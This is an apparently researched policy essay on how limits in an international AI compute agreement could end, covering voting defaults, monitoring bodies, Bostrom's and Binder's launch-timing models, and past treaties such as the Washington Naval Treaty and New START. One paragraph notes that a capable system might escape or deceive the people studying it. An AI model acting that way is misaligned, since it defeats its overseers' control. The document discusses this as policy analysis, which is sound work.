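The effect of a default rule is easiest to see with two parties, a cautious one that wants to keep the limits for longer and one that is eager to develop frontier AI.

| Cautious party wants to | Eager party wants to | Result if limits continue by default | Result if limits lapse by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the limits | keep the limits | They stay | They stay |
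| keep the limits | lift the limits | They stay | They end |
| lift the limits | lift the limits | They end | They end |

A cautious government can keep the limits in place if ending them requires both governments to agree, and an eager one can end them if keeping them requires both to agree. The two rules give different results only in the middle row, but they also affect the bargaining. An eager government that will get its way in a deadlock has no reason to accept demanding conditions. Under Finke's plan, the easiest way for a company to obtain release might be to persuade its government to keep talking until the deadline. If the limits continue by default, a cautious government can always ask for more evidence.

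The United Nations sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s had no end date, and the conditions for lifting them were vague enough that members of the Security Council disagreed about what Iraq had to do. According to MERIP (1995), this gave each of the five permanent members a "reverse veto", because the Council could not change the sanctions without all five. Boon, in *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, argues that clear criteria for lifting sanctions make them more effective. Clear criteria would help an AI agreement too, but a government could still dispute whether a rival had met them.

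Fear of this kind of deadlock can prevent an agreement in the first place. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) models two politicians who must both consent to adopt a policy and to repeal it. The one who likes the policy less may refuse it even when it would be useful now, because the other could later block its repeal. The reluctant politician may accept a clumsy policy more readily, since even its supporter will want to repeal it once conditions improve. By this reasoning, governments might agree to a blunt cap that obstructs harmless work sooner than to a well-designed one, although the effect disappears when the two sides' preferences are very far apart.

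Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that the problem continues after the agreement starts. In their model, two players vote repeatedly on two options, and the current option stays unless both vote to change it. Their preferences change between votes. Each player knows that today's result will be the default at the next vote, so each votes for an option only if its benefit today exceeds some threshold. With one more vote to come, the threshold for supporting the limits is

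threshold = −δ × E[value of the limits to that player × D],

where E is an average over what might happen by the next vote, D is 1 if the players then disagree and 0 if they agree, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the future.

For example, suppose there is a 40% chance of disagreement at the next review, in which case the limits will be worth 5 to the cautious party and −5 to the eager one. If δ is 0.9, the cautious party's threshold is −0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = −1.8, and the eager party's is +1.8. The cautious party will vote to keep the limits even if they are worth as little as −1.8 to it this year, and the eager party will vote against them unless they are worth more than 1.8 to it. If the parties are patient enough, they can reach complete gridlock, in which new evidence does not change the outcome, even if their preferences are very similar.

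Before accepting a higher cap, a cautious government may need to believe both that the cap is safe this year and that it could bring the old one back. The model probably understates this worry, because each decision in it affects only one period, apart from setting the next default. In reality, a dangerous system built during a relaxation might be impossible to undo.

### Rules between lapsing and continuing

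Dziuda and Loeper find that a default fixed in advance usually makes the players better off, because each can then vote for what suits current conditions. They describe this as an automatic sunset clause. In an AI agreement, the parties could keep the limits permanent and apply the sunset to any relaxation. For example, the parties might raise the cap for two years, after which it would return to its earlier level unless both agreed to renew the increase. A cautious government could then try a higher cap without needing its rival's permission to end the trial, although any models trained during the trial would still exist.

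The Security Council used this idea in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any state in the deal could report that another was seriously breaking its commitments, and the old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted (Galbraith, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, 2015). In September 2025 a resolution to keep them lifted failed, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions (United Nations meeting record). The sanctions then returned (JURIST, *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

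**Partial lapse.** If the parties deadlock, the cap could rise by a fixed step and then stay there. The eager party would get a higher cap, and the cautious party would keep the inspections. But a cap fixed in FLOP already loosens as training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a tenfold step after five years would raise the total loosening from 243-fold to 2,430-fold. To find a real midpoint between their positions, the parties would have to define the step by what the resulting models could do.

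**A shrinking majority.** The share of votes needed to lift the limits could fall over time, perhaps from unanimity to three-quarters and then to half. With two parties, the requirement can only fall from two votes to one, which immediately shifts the decision from the cautious party to the eager one. A larger council would make the change more gradual, but the great powers would have to accept being outvoted. The legal scholar David Caron suggested that the Security Council could include in a measure an easier voting rule for ending it. According to Opinio Juris' *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015), a lawyer at one permanent member's mission gave a "quick and dismissive" reaction when Caron described the idea. The United States and China would probably react similarly, and either could withdraw if it lost a vote.

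**An outside assessor.** The parties could also let someone else decide when the condition has been met. Galbraith separates such an arrangement into who can act, the standard they apply, and the delay before the change takes effect. One UN resolution ended sanctions after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton Accords, the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia. Under the Iran deal, the earlier sanctions ended when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had taken certain steps. An official could check those facts, but an assessor of AI would have to judge how much risk remains and how much is acceptable.

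It might be more realistic to let the assessor decide only which default applies. If the assessor found that the risk had fallen far enough, the limits would lapse unless both parties voted to keep them. Otherwise, they would continue unless both voted to end them. Governments could still overrule the assessor if they agreed, but the outcome of a deadlock would depend on the assessor's finding instead of always favouring the same side. Companies and governments would work hard to influence the assessor and would fight over its appointment.

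### Whether the monitoring body would give up its power

The people who enforce the limits would depend on them for their jobs, budgets and influence. In the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes to the compute thresholds and runs the tests that inform those changes, so it could prolong the halt by finding each year's evidence insufficient.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, such as the central AI facilities, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. They suggest limiting abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid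 Extinction* adds that international cooperation to build an "off switch" for AI development would help prevent authoritarian lock-in.

This is a good argument for signing if one shares their expectations about superintelligence, but it leaves open how the monitoring would end once the danger had passed. The draft does include some checks on the technical body. Its head serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council can dismiss them. But the Council acts by consensus, so either government could protect a head it liked. Either could also refuse to approve the budget, so the body would need continuing support from both.

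Finke's plan gives the organisation a different incentive. The agreement ends unless the parties accept the organisation's conditions or an extension, so the staff would have reason to write terms that the least worried government would sign. If the limits continued by default, the staff could keep their jobs without ever proposing acceptable terms.

A monitoring body can also be too easy to remove. The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate each year. In March 2024 thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to renew it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the renewal (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*). The panel had been reporting on Russia's own arms trade with North Korea. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North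 Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) reports that Russia had first proposed making the sanctions themselves subject to yearly renewal, which would have let it veto those too. If an AI agreement kept its cap by default but had to renew its inspectors' mandate every year, either power could remove the inspectors on its own, leaving the cap in force with nobody to check it.

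## Formal models of how long to wait

Whatever voting rule the parties choose, they will need some idea of how much remaining risk they would accept when lifting the limits. A few philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of this choice, in which someone decides when to launch a superintelligent system. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but it leaves people exposed to background risk, which is everything else that could kill them, from cancer to nuclear war. The best time to launch is when the background risk from waiting another year equals the resulting reduction in launch risk.

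The models apply best to the last step in relaxing an agreement, which allows someone to build a system that nobody could later switch off.

### The simplest stopping rule

The most detailed treatment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, who credits a simpler model to Binder (2021). In Binder's model, the only goal is humanity's long-run survival. Each year brings a chance h of extinction from other causes. A launch would cause extinction with probability r, and safety research reduces r at a rate of k a year. If the launch goes well, the new system protects humanity from the other dangers too. The chance of long-run survival from a launch after t years is then

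e^(−ht) × (1 − r).

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it. Another year of waiting raises the second factor by about k × r, because research has removed some of the risk. It costs about h × (1 − r), because humanity may die out before it can enjoy a successful launch. The two are equal when

r = h / (h + k).

Suppose launching an AI system carries a risk r of human extinction, r falls at a proportional rate k per year while the launch is delayed, and other causes carry a constant extinction risk of m per year. Waiting improves humanity's odds of survival until r falls to m/(m + k), after which further delay worsens them. If m is 0.1% and k is 0.1, the best time to launch is when r is about 1%. If the background risk never disappears, launching eventually becomes worthwhile however dangerous the system is, because humanity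 would otherwise die out eventually.

A government that cares mostly about its own survival will use a higher h. If it puts its yearly risk of destruction in a nuclear war at 1%, it should accept a risk of about 9% from launching the AI. Safety research can then backfire. If a new technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk reached 1%. An agreement can prevent this, but only if that government cannot lift the limits alone.

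The parties should also account for the risk that their agreement fails. If there is a 2% chance each year (h) that someone secretly launches a system that kills everyone, and k is still 0.1, the acceptable risk for an open launch rises to about 17%. Better verification lowers h, so the parties can wait for stronger evidence of safety.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom instead asks when launching superintelligence would do the most for people who are already alive. This approach, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, gives no weight to people who might be born later. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

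The first version of the model has only two options, launching now or never. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence brought everyone's yearly chance of death down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. When a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. A much smaller medical benefit would still justify a large risk. If people gained only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

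Very few people would choose between now and never, so the next version allows waiting. It assumes a constant yearly death rate of m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A launch after t years gives the average person an expected

(1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − r) × 1,400

more years of life. The first term counts the years before the launch, and the second counts the years after it for people who live to see it. The total is highest when

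r = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

This has nearly the same form as Binder's rule, with individual death in place of extinction. Because people die far more often than species go extinct, the acceptable risk is much higher.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually short. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. The delay is shorter when research reduces the risk quickly, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The delay is longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

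### One example under both rules

Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20% risk and that k is 0.2, which means the risk falls by about 18% a year. These illustrative numbers come from neither paper. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the launch under Binder's rule comes after about 18 years, at about 0.5% risk. Under Bostrom's rule, with the same AI and the same safety research, it comes after about 3 years, at about 11% risk.

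| | Launch now | Launch after 3.1 years | Launch after 18.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the launch | 20% | 10.8% | 0.5% |
| Chance of long-run survival | 80% | 89% | 98% |
| Expected remaining life of a person alive today | 1,120 years | 1,159 years | 893 years |

This gap comes from a value judgement. Binder's rule leaves out ordinary deaths, including those of people who would have lived for centuries if the launch had come earlier. Bostrom's rule treats extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. The parties to an agreement could accept the same evidence about AI and still disagree by 15 years about when to lift the limits.

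The death rate in Bostrom's model also makes the wait too short. A constant annual rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan but overstates deaths in the near term, since most people die in old age. The 170,000 deaths a day are about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, while the model assumes 2.5%. At the actual rate, the same example gives a launch after nine years at about 3% risk. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, which would shorten the wait somewhat, but waiting several years still fits the person-affecting view better than waiting three.

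The best date also depends on a person's age and health. In the example, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, and someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait about five years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally favour earlier dates, and that giving extra weight to the worst off also supports an earlier date. Anyone who thinks a person has already had a full life by about seventy would favour a later date. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people tire of old age because of its illnesses and losses, which superintelligence might cure.

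### Discounting and risk aversion

Many governments give less weight to benefits that arrive later. Bostrom tests a discount rate of 3% a year, at which 1,400 years of life count as about 33 and the ordinary 40 years as about 18. In the choice between now and never, discounting alone cuts the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-third century as highly as one in the 2030s.

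Two more changes have opposite effects on the best delay. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, people lose more by waiting. If people are risk-averse, so that each extra year of life matters less to them than the one before, they should want more safety before risking the years they already have. The table gives the best delay in some of Bostrom's cases, adding one change at a time.

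| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Counting life-years only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good after launch | Risk aversion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | No delay | 29 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
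| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

These choices hardly matter when safety research moves quickly, but when it is slow they can change the answer from an immediate launch to a wait of decades. Even the launch dates in the cautious column can carry risks that few governments would accept. For example, when the starting risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, the launch comes after 32 years and still has a 58% chance of killing everyone.

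### Waiting before or after the system exists

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks the pace will increase sharply once researchers have the real system, because they can then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. The next version of the model therefore splits the wait into Phase 1, which lasts until developers can build the system, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

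In Phase 2, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first three and a half months, then by 25% over the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, depending on the scenario, and by 2% a year after that. If the system already exists, the best pause in the scenario with slower later progress is about 1.3 years when the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years when it is 80% or more. Both pauses end when the assumed progress slows down, which happens at 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. The model is useful for seeing what a burst of safety progress would imply, but it gives no evidence that one will happen.

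Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up Phase 1. Suppose the system is ten years away, its risk today would be 20%, and safety work before it exists lowers that by 5% a year. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 8.7 years ahead of the original schedule.

A compute cap delays the building of the system, when waiting adds the least safety under Bostrom's assumptions, and by itself it adds no pause afterwards. Parties that accepted those assumptions would want an agreement that allowed development up to the dangerous point and halted it there.

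The model assumes no risk between building the system and launching it. Supporters of a halt expect much of the danger in that period, since a sufficiently capable system might escape or deceive the people studying it. If they are right, the danger begins when the system is built, and the burst of safety progress that follows comes too late to help. Both sides would learn something from how well developers control the strongest systems below the cap.

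Better medicine could lengthen the best pause. If death rates fell to their post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the pause for a starting risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the same scenario, and to 15 years with a lower discount rate. This strengthens the case for the medical exceptions in the MIRI draft, because people who live longer lose less by waiting. Bostrom doubts that medicine would improve so quickly, since new treatments need long trials. He thinks nearly superintelligent systems are more likely to make the world more dangerous. Doubling the death rate in the model shortens most of the pauses.

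### Letting test results set the date

In the last version of the model, unlike the earlier ones, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r, and the decision-maker updates the odds after each result.

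The solution is a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep waiting for each date and set of test results. Repeated passes bring the launch forward and repeated failures push it back. This dependence on results is the paper's strongest argument for ending an agreement based on evidence instead of on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, because the time saved is worth more than the added risk.

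The gain from testing is small, at most 3.6% in any of the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this to assuming infrequent and insensitive tests. Such a test gives very little information about moderate risks. A system with a 10% risk has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing ten tests in a row, and a system with a 20% risk has an 11% chance (0.8^10). Ten passes therefore favour the lower risk by only about 3 to 1. If researchers cut the risk by a fifth between tests, as the model assumes, the ratio is below 2 to 1. One failure is more informative, since it doubles the odds of the higher risk and cancels out about six passes.

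Showing that the risk had fallen to the 0.5% in the earlier example would take far more evidence. A system would have to pass more than 200 consecutive tests before the results favoured a risk of 0.5% over 1% by 3 to 1. On Bostrom's schedule, researchers would run only sixteen tests while bringing the risk down from 20% to 0.5%. An agreement that required a risk this low would need better evidence than these pass-or-fail tests, such as an understanding of why the system behaves as it does.

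### Economic growth as the reason to launch

Economists have studied the same trade with money as the main benefit. In a model by Jones (2024), which Bostrom cites among the earlier work, a planner can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner should switch it off when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

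Surveys suggest that Americans value an extra year of life at about six times average yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them, while staying alive matters at least as much. With 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner should stop the AI when the multiple reaches ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, the AI runs for 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that happiness has an upper limit, the AI runs for about four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point falls to five. The multiple is already above that, so the planner should never turn the AI on.

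Growth alone is therefore a weak reason to accept a large risk, unless people keep valuing extra wealth highly even when they are already rich. As Bostrom notes, the tolerable risk is much higher in this model if AI also reduces mortality. A government will have a stronger case for relaxing the limits if it can point to medical benefits.

Houlden (2024) extended this model by adding 2% growth without AI, so people lose less by going without it. In one case, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 to 15 years. Houlden also modeled a six-month pause that cut the later yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by about 3%. Where it didn't help, it lowered that value by around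 0.4%.

Houlden's original results showed few cases where pausing was worthwhile when the planner could choose the pause's length. According to a correction in August 2025, the code had found local optima, dates that were better than those just before or after but not necessarily the best overall. With the new code, pausing is best in some cases that the old search missed. A treaty body could make the same mistake by asking each year only whether one more year would help. It might then lift the limits during a slow period for safety research, even though a much longer wait would have been worthwhile once research picked up.

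Aschenbrenner (2020) suggests a different danger in waiting. According to Bostrom's summary, it describes a "time of perils" in which societies can build doomsday technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may improve long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it raises near-term risk. This is a good argument against limits that slow the whole economy. It applies less to a cap on the largest training runs, which would not affect most sources of growth.

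### Whether people care only about the living

Bostrom's person-affecting view drew the most criticism. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the comments under the paper's online version, several readers pointed out that existing people want their children to have good lives and do not want the world to end. One critic argued that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to lead a happy life.

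Even a little concern for later generations makes the wait much longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. The launch risk would then be about 6%, compared with almost 19% at 8 months. Assuming people would give up half of their life expectancy lengthened every wait in the basic table to at least 28 years. This rerun probably weakens the case for an early launch more than any of the moral objections do, since many people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to cut the chance of human extinction by two-thirds.

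Bostrom replied that the paper states its assumptions openly and that the person-affecting view is one component of a sensible moral position, which might also include concern for future generations. The paper sets aside the question of which date would minimise the risk of extinction. On children, Bostrom argued that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. This argument covers living relatives but not descendants who would never exist. He also noted, correctly, that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on the distant future. As the critic answered, though, caring less about the future is far from being indifferent to extinction.

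Another reader restated the 97% result by noting that, in the two-option model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it will probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, which does not make the risk acceptable, and that killing people differs morally from allowing a technology to develop.

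Readers also complained that the model leaves out other routes to longer life, such as biotechnology or preserving people at very low temperatures for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer.

### Whether the advice to wait would ever run out

The basic model eventually allows a launch, provided that safety research makes progress. One reader worried that it never would, because if the average person always has 40 years left, an analyst who calculates a three-year wait today might calculate another three-year wait next year. In the worked example, the risk falls from 20% to about 16% after one year, leaving a two-year wait. The acceptable risk stays at 11%, and the actual risk eventually falls to that level.

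The wait can keep getting longer if the parties find new dangers as fast as they remove old ones, or if their research stalls. Bostrom adds that people often put off an unpleasant step each time it comes close, and that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group of leaders will have its own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent endless delay in an ordinary market, so Bostrom is more concerned about "a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing." Most of the bodies that the published proposals would create fit that description.

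Agreeing on an acceptable level of risk in advance would partly solve this problem. Leaders who had committed to 5% could still dispute the risk estimate, but to ask for three more years they would have to explain why the risk was still above 5% or why the limit should change.

### Unknown risks and unknown progress

Estimates of r, the risk from superintelligence, range from almost nothing to near certainty, and no one has measured k, the rate at which safety research reduces it. Critics of a halt expect it to slow that research, which would make k depend on the agreement. The next table repeats the worked example with different values of k and a starting risk of 20%.

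| Rate of safety progress (k) | For long-run survival | For people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wait 46 years, launch at 2% | Launch now, at 20% |
| 0.2 | Wait 18 years, launch at 0.5% | Wait 3 years, launch at 11% |
| 0.5 | Wait 9 years, launch at 0.2% | Wait 3 years, launch at 5% |

If safety research progresses slowly, a party that cares most about humanity's survival would see a reason to keep the limits for decades, but a party that cares most about its present citizens could see a reason to stop waiting. Finke's preparedness condition, under which progress in safety research allows the limits to end, fits the first party's reasoning. Under the second party's reasoning, a lack of progress might also end the limits. The parties would do better to agree on how to respond to slow progress before they sign, when neither knows how the research will go.

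Under the survival rule, with k at 0.2 and an acceptable risk of 0.5%, the wait is about 12 years if the initial risk is 5% and 23 years if it is 50%. A tenfold increase in the initial risk therefore only roughly doubles the wait. The parties could agree on a stopping point even if they disagreed widely about the danger today, as long as they agreed on the background risk and the pace of research.

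### Bostrom's warning about badly run pauses

The models assume that one careful person chooses the launch date. Bostrom stresses that no such person exists and that the results do not support any particular policy. A pause might come too early and seem pointless, making people refuse another when it would help. It might drive development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, or exempt the military and so push AI towards weapons. It might also create a hardware overhang or require an enforcement system that itself becomes oppressive. Some readers thought these dangers exaggerated. One argued that a pause in 2023 might have been premature, but that one in 2026 probably would not be.

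Bostrom considers it relatively safe for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium carries more risk of lasting too long. An international ban avoids some of the problems of a national one, such as military exemptions, but is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere. A ban would also be harder to lift if it came from a movement that had taught the public to see superintelligence as shameful, because the movement would find it hard to announce that the time had come to build it.

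Bostrom views a short international suspension more favourably. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, work on the critical safety problems, and then resume. Inspectors could possibly check that the countries' biggest AI centres were idle. A short suspension fits the model's assumption that safety work progresses rapidly at that stage. If that progress did not come, the suspension would expire with the risk still high, and the two governments would have to negotiate an extension while their developers waited to restart.

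## How earlier treaties and moratoria ended

Bostrom's fear that an international ban on AI would become permanent is partly a claim about history. Governments and scientists have limited dangerous or valuable activities many times in the past century. Some of those limits ended within a few years, and others remain in place decades after a promised review. The table compares ten well-known cases.

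| Limit | Exit terms | Who judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Any party could end it from the end of 1936, with two years' notice | Each party alone | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | A conference after 25 years to choose how long to extend it | A majority of the parties | Indefinite extension in 1995 |
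| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Each party alone | The United States left in 2002, which ended it |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date; adjustable after scientific reviews | Consensus, or two-thirds of those voting | Repeated tightening; still in force |
| New START, 2010 | Expiry after ten years, extendable by up to five | Both parties together | One extension, a Russian suspension, expiry in 2026 |
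| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | A fixed date or a finding by inspectors, whichever came first | The inspectors, or else the calendar | The date arrived without the finding |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists, then a US agency | Guidelines replaced the moratorium and then loosened |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new policy for reviewing projects | The US government | Lifted in 2017; new limits in 2025 |
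| Commercial whaling, 1982 | A scientific review by 1990 | Three-quarters of those voting | Still in place |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | A binding system of mining rules must exist first | The treaty parties, by large majorities | Still in place |

These ten cases are more useful for showing how a particular exit rule can go wrong than for showing how often such rules work. Ten is too few to show that, and people remember these ones because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. In none of them did the technology improve as quickly as AI does.

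### Expiry dates

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy after the First World War. It allowed Japan 315,000 tons of replacement battleships, against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, and stopped almost all new battleship construction for ten years. According to the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the official Foreign Relations of the United States series, any of the five could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before 31 December 1936. A government did not have to show that naval rivalry had eased or give any other reason.

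At first the parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty went further than it required. In the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, they gave up nearly all their rights to start replacement battleships before 1937. But Japan resented its lower quota, and on 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it was ending the Washington treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected this. Japan demanded equality at the conference that followed and walked out in January 1936.

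The two-year notice period warned the other navies but also gave Japan time to prepare. Japanese designers began work on the battleship *Yamato* in 1934, and construction began in November 1937, ten months after the limits ended. At about 64,000 tons, the ship was nearly twice the treaty limit. Finke expects AI developers to prepare for a fixed expiry date in the same way.

The Washington Naval Treaty led navies to put more effort into ships that it limited less tightly. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but set no limit on the number of cruisers, so navies built many of them at that limit. Each party could also convert two battleships that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, and the United States turned two unfinished hulls into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Carriers proved more important than battleships in the Second World War. The negotiators had foreseen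 something like this, since they required a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments." A cap on training compute would probably push developers towards better training methods in the same way, and eight years would be far too long to wait before reviewing it.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, had a ten-year term. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) notes that the parties could extend it by no more than five years. They extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed and two weeks after Joe Biden became president. The previous administration had wanted a different deal, so the treaty might have ended if it had been due to expire a month earlier.

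Verification under New START broke down years before the treaty's limits expired. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States then stopped sharing data too. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without such an agreement. Under an AI agreement, data-centre inspections might likewise end years before anyone formally lifted the cap, and the parties would then know much less about whether relaxing it was safe.

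The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a deadline that could not end it by accident. Several countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, resisted a permanent commitment in the 1960s. The treaty therefore required a conference 25 years after it entered into force in 1970. There, a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it lapse.

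In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers promised to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and accepted stronger regular reviews. But countries without nuclear weapons could no longer withhold renewal to press for disarmament. Many of them were dissatisfied with later progress on disarmament, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. According to Finke, 95 states have signed a separate treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear power has.

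An AI agreement could follow the 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by letting the parties decide at the deadline only how long to extend it. This would help prevent the limits from ending too early, but the parties would need another way to loosen them. Countries that gave up frontier development in exchange for a share of its benefits would also have a reason to keep extensions short, because they could ask at each renewal whether they had received their share.

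### Withdrawal on a government's own judgement

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. It had no end date, but either party could withdraw under an extraordinary-events clause like the one in the MIRI draft. Helfer points out that arms control agreements are unusual in requiring a government to explain its withdrawal, but they generally let that government judge whether its explanation is good enough.

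The United States gave the required six months' notice of its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001. George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered the country's defence against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks." This threat came from third parties, so the case for leaving didn't depend on a Russian violation. The treaty had only two parties, so the American withdrawal ended it. Russia's first reaction was mild, and the two presidents signed a new agreement on warheads in May 2002. But the day after the withdrawal took effect in June, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier agreement that would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new strategic weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

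This is close to the case Finke considers most likely for AI, in which a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The United States could leave an AI treaty because of that country even if China was complying fully. China would then have to respond to an unrestricted United States, whatever the reason for the withdrawal.

North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. (Finke's summary gives six months.) It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended that notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many governments rejected this claim and still treat North Korea as a party, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could at least specify that a government that suspends its notice must start the whole period again.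 Otherwise, a state could suspend a twelve-month notice on its second-to-last day and then threaten for years to leave with one day's notice.

Longer delays before withdrawal can work when the main danger is a change of government. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, no country could give notice during the first three years, and withdrawal then took another year. Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017. Huikuri (2023) notes that it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, and that the United States was out for 107 days before Biden rejoined. Trump gave notice again in 2025, when the three-year bar no longer applied, so the second exit took only a year.

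The United States could tolerate a four-year delay in leaving the Paris Agreement because it lost little by remaining a party. The agreement also lets each country choose its own emissions target. A government that feared a rival was about to overtake it in AI would lose much more by waiting, and might break the rules instead. Finke's four-month notice period avoids that problem but gives no protection against a sudden change of policy, because it is much shorter than a presidential term.

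### A date or a finding, whichever came first

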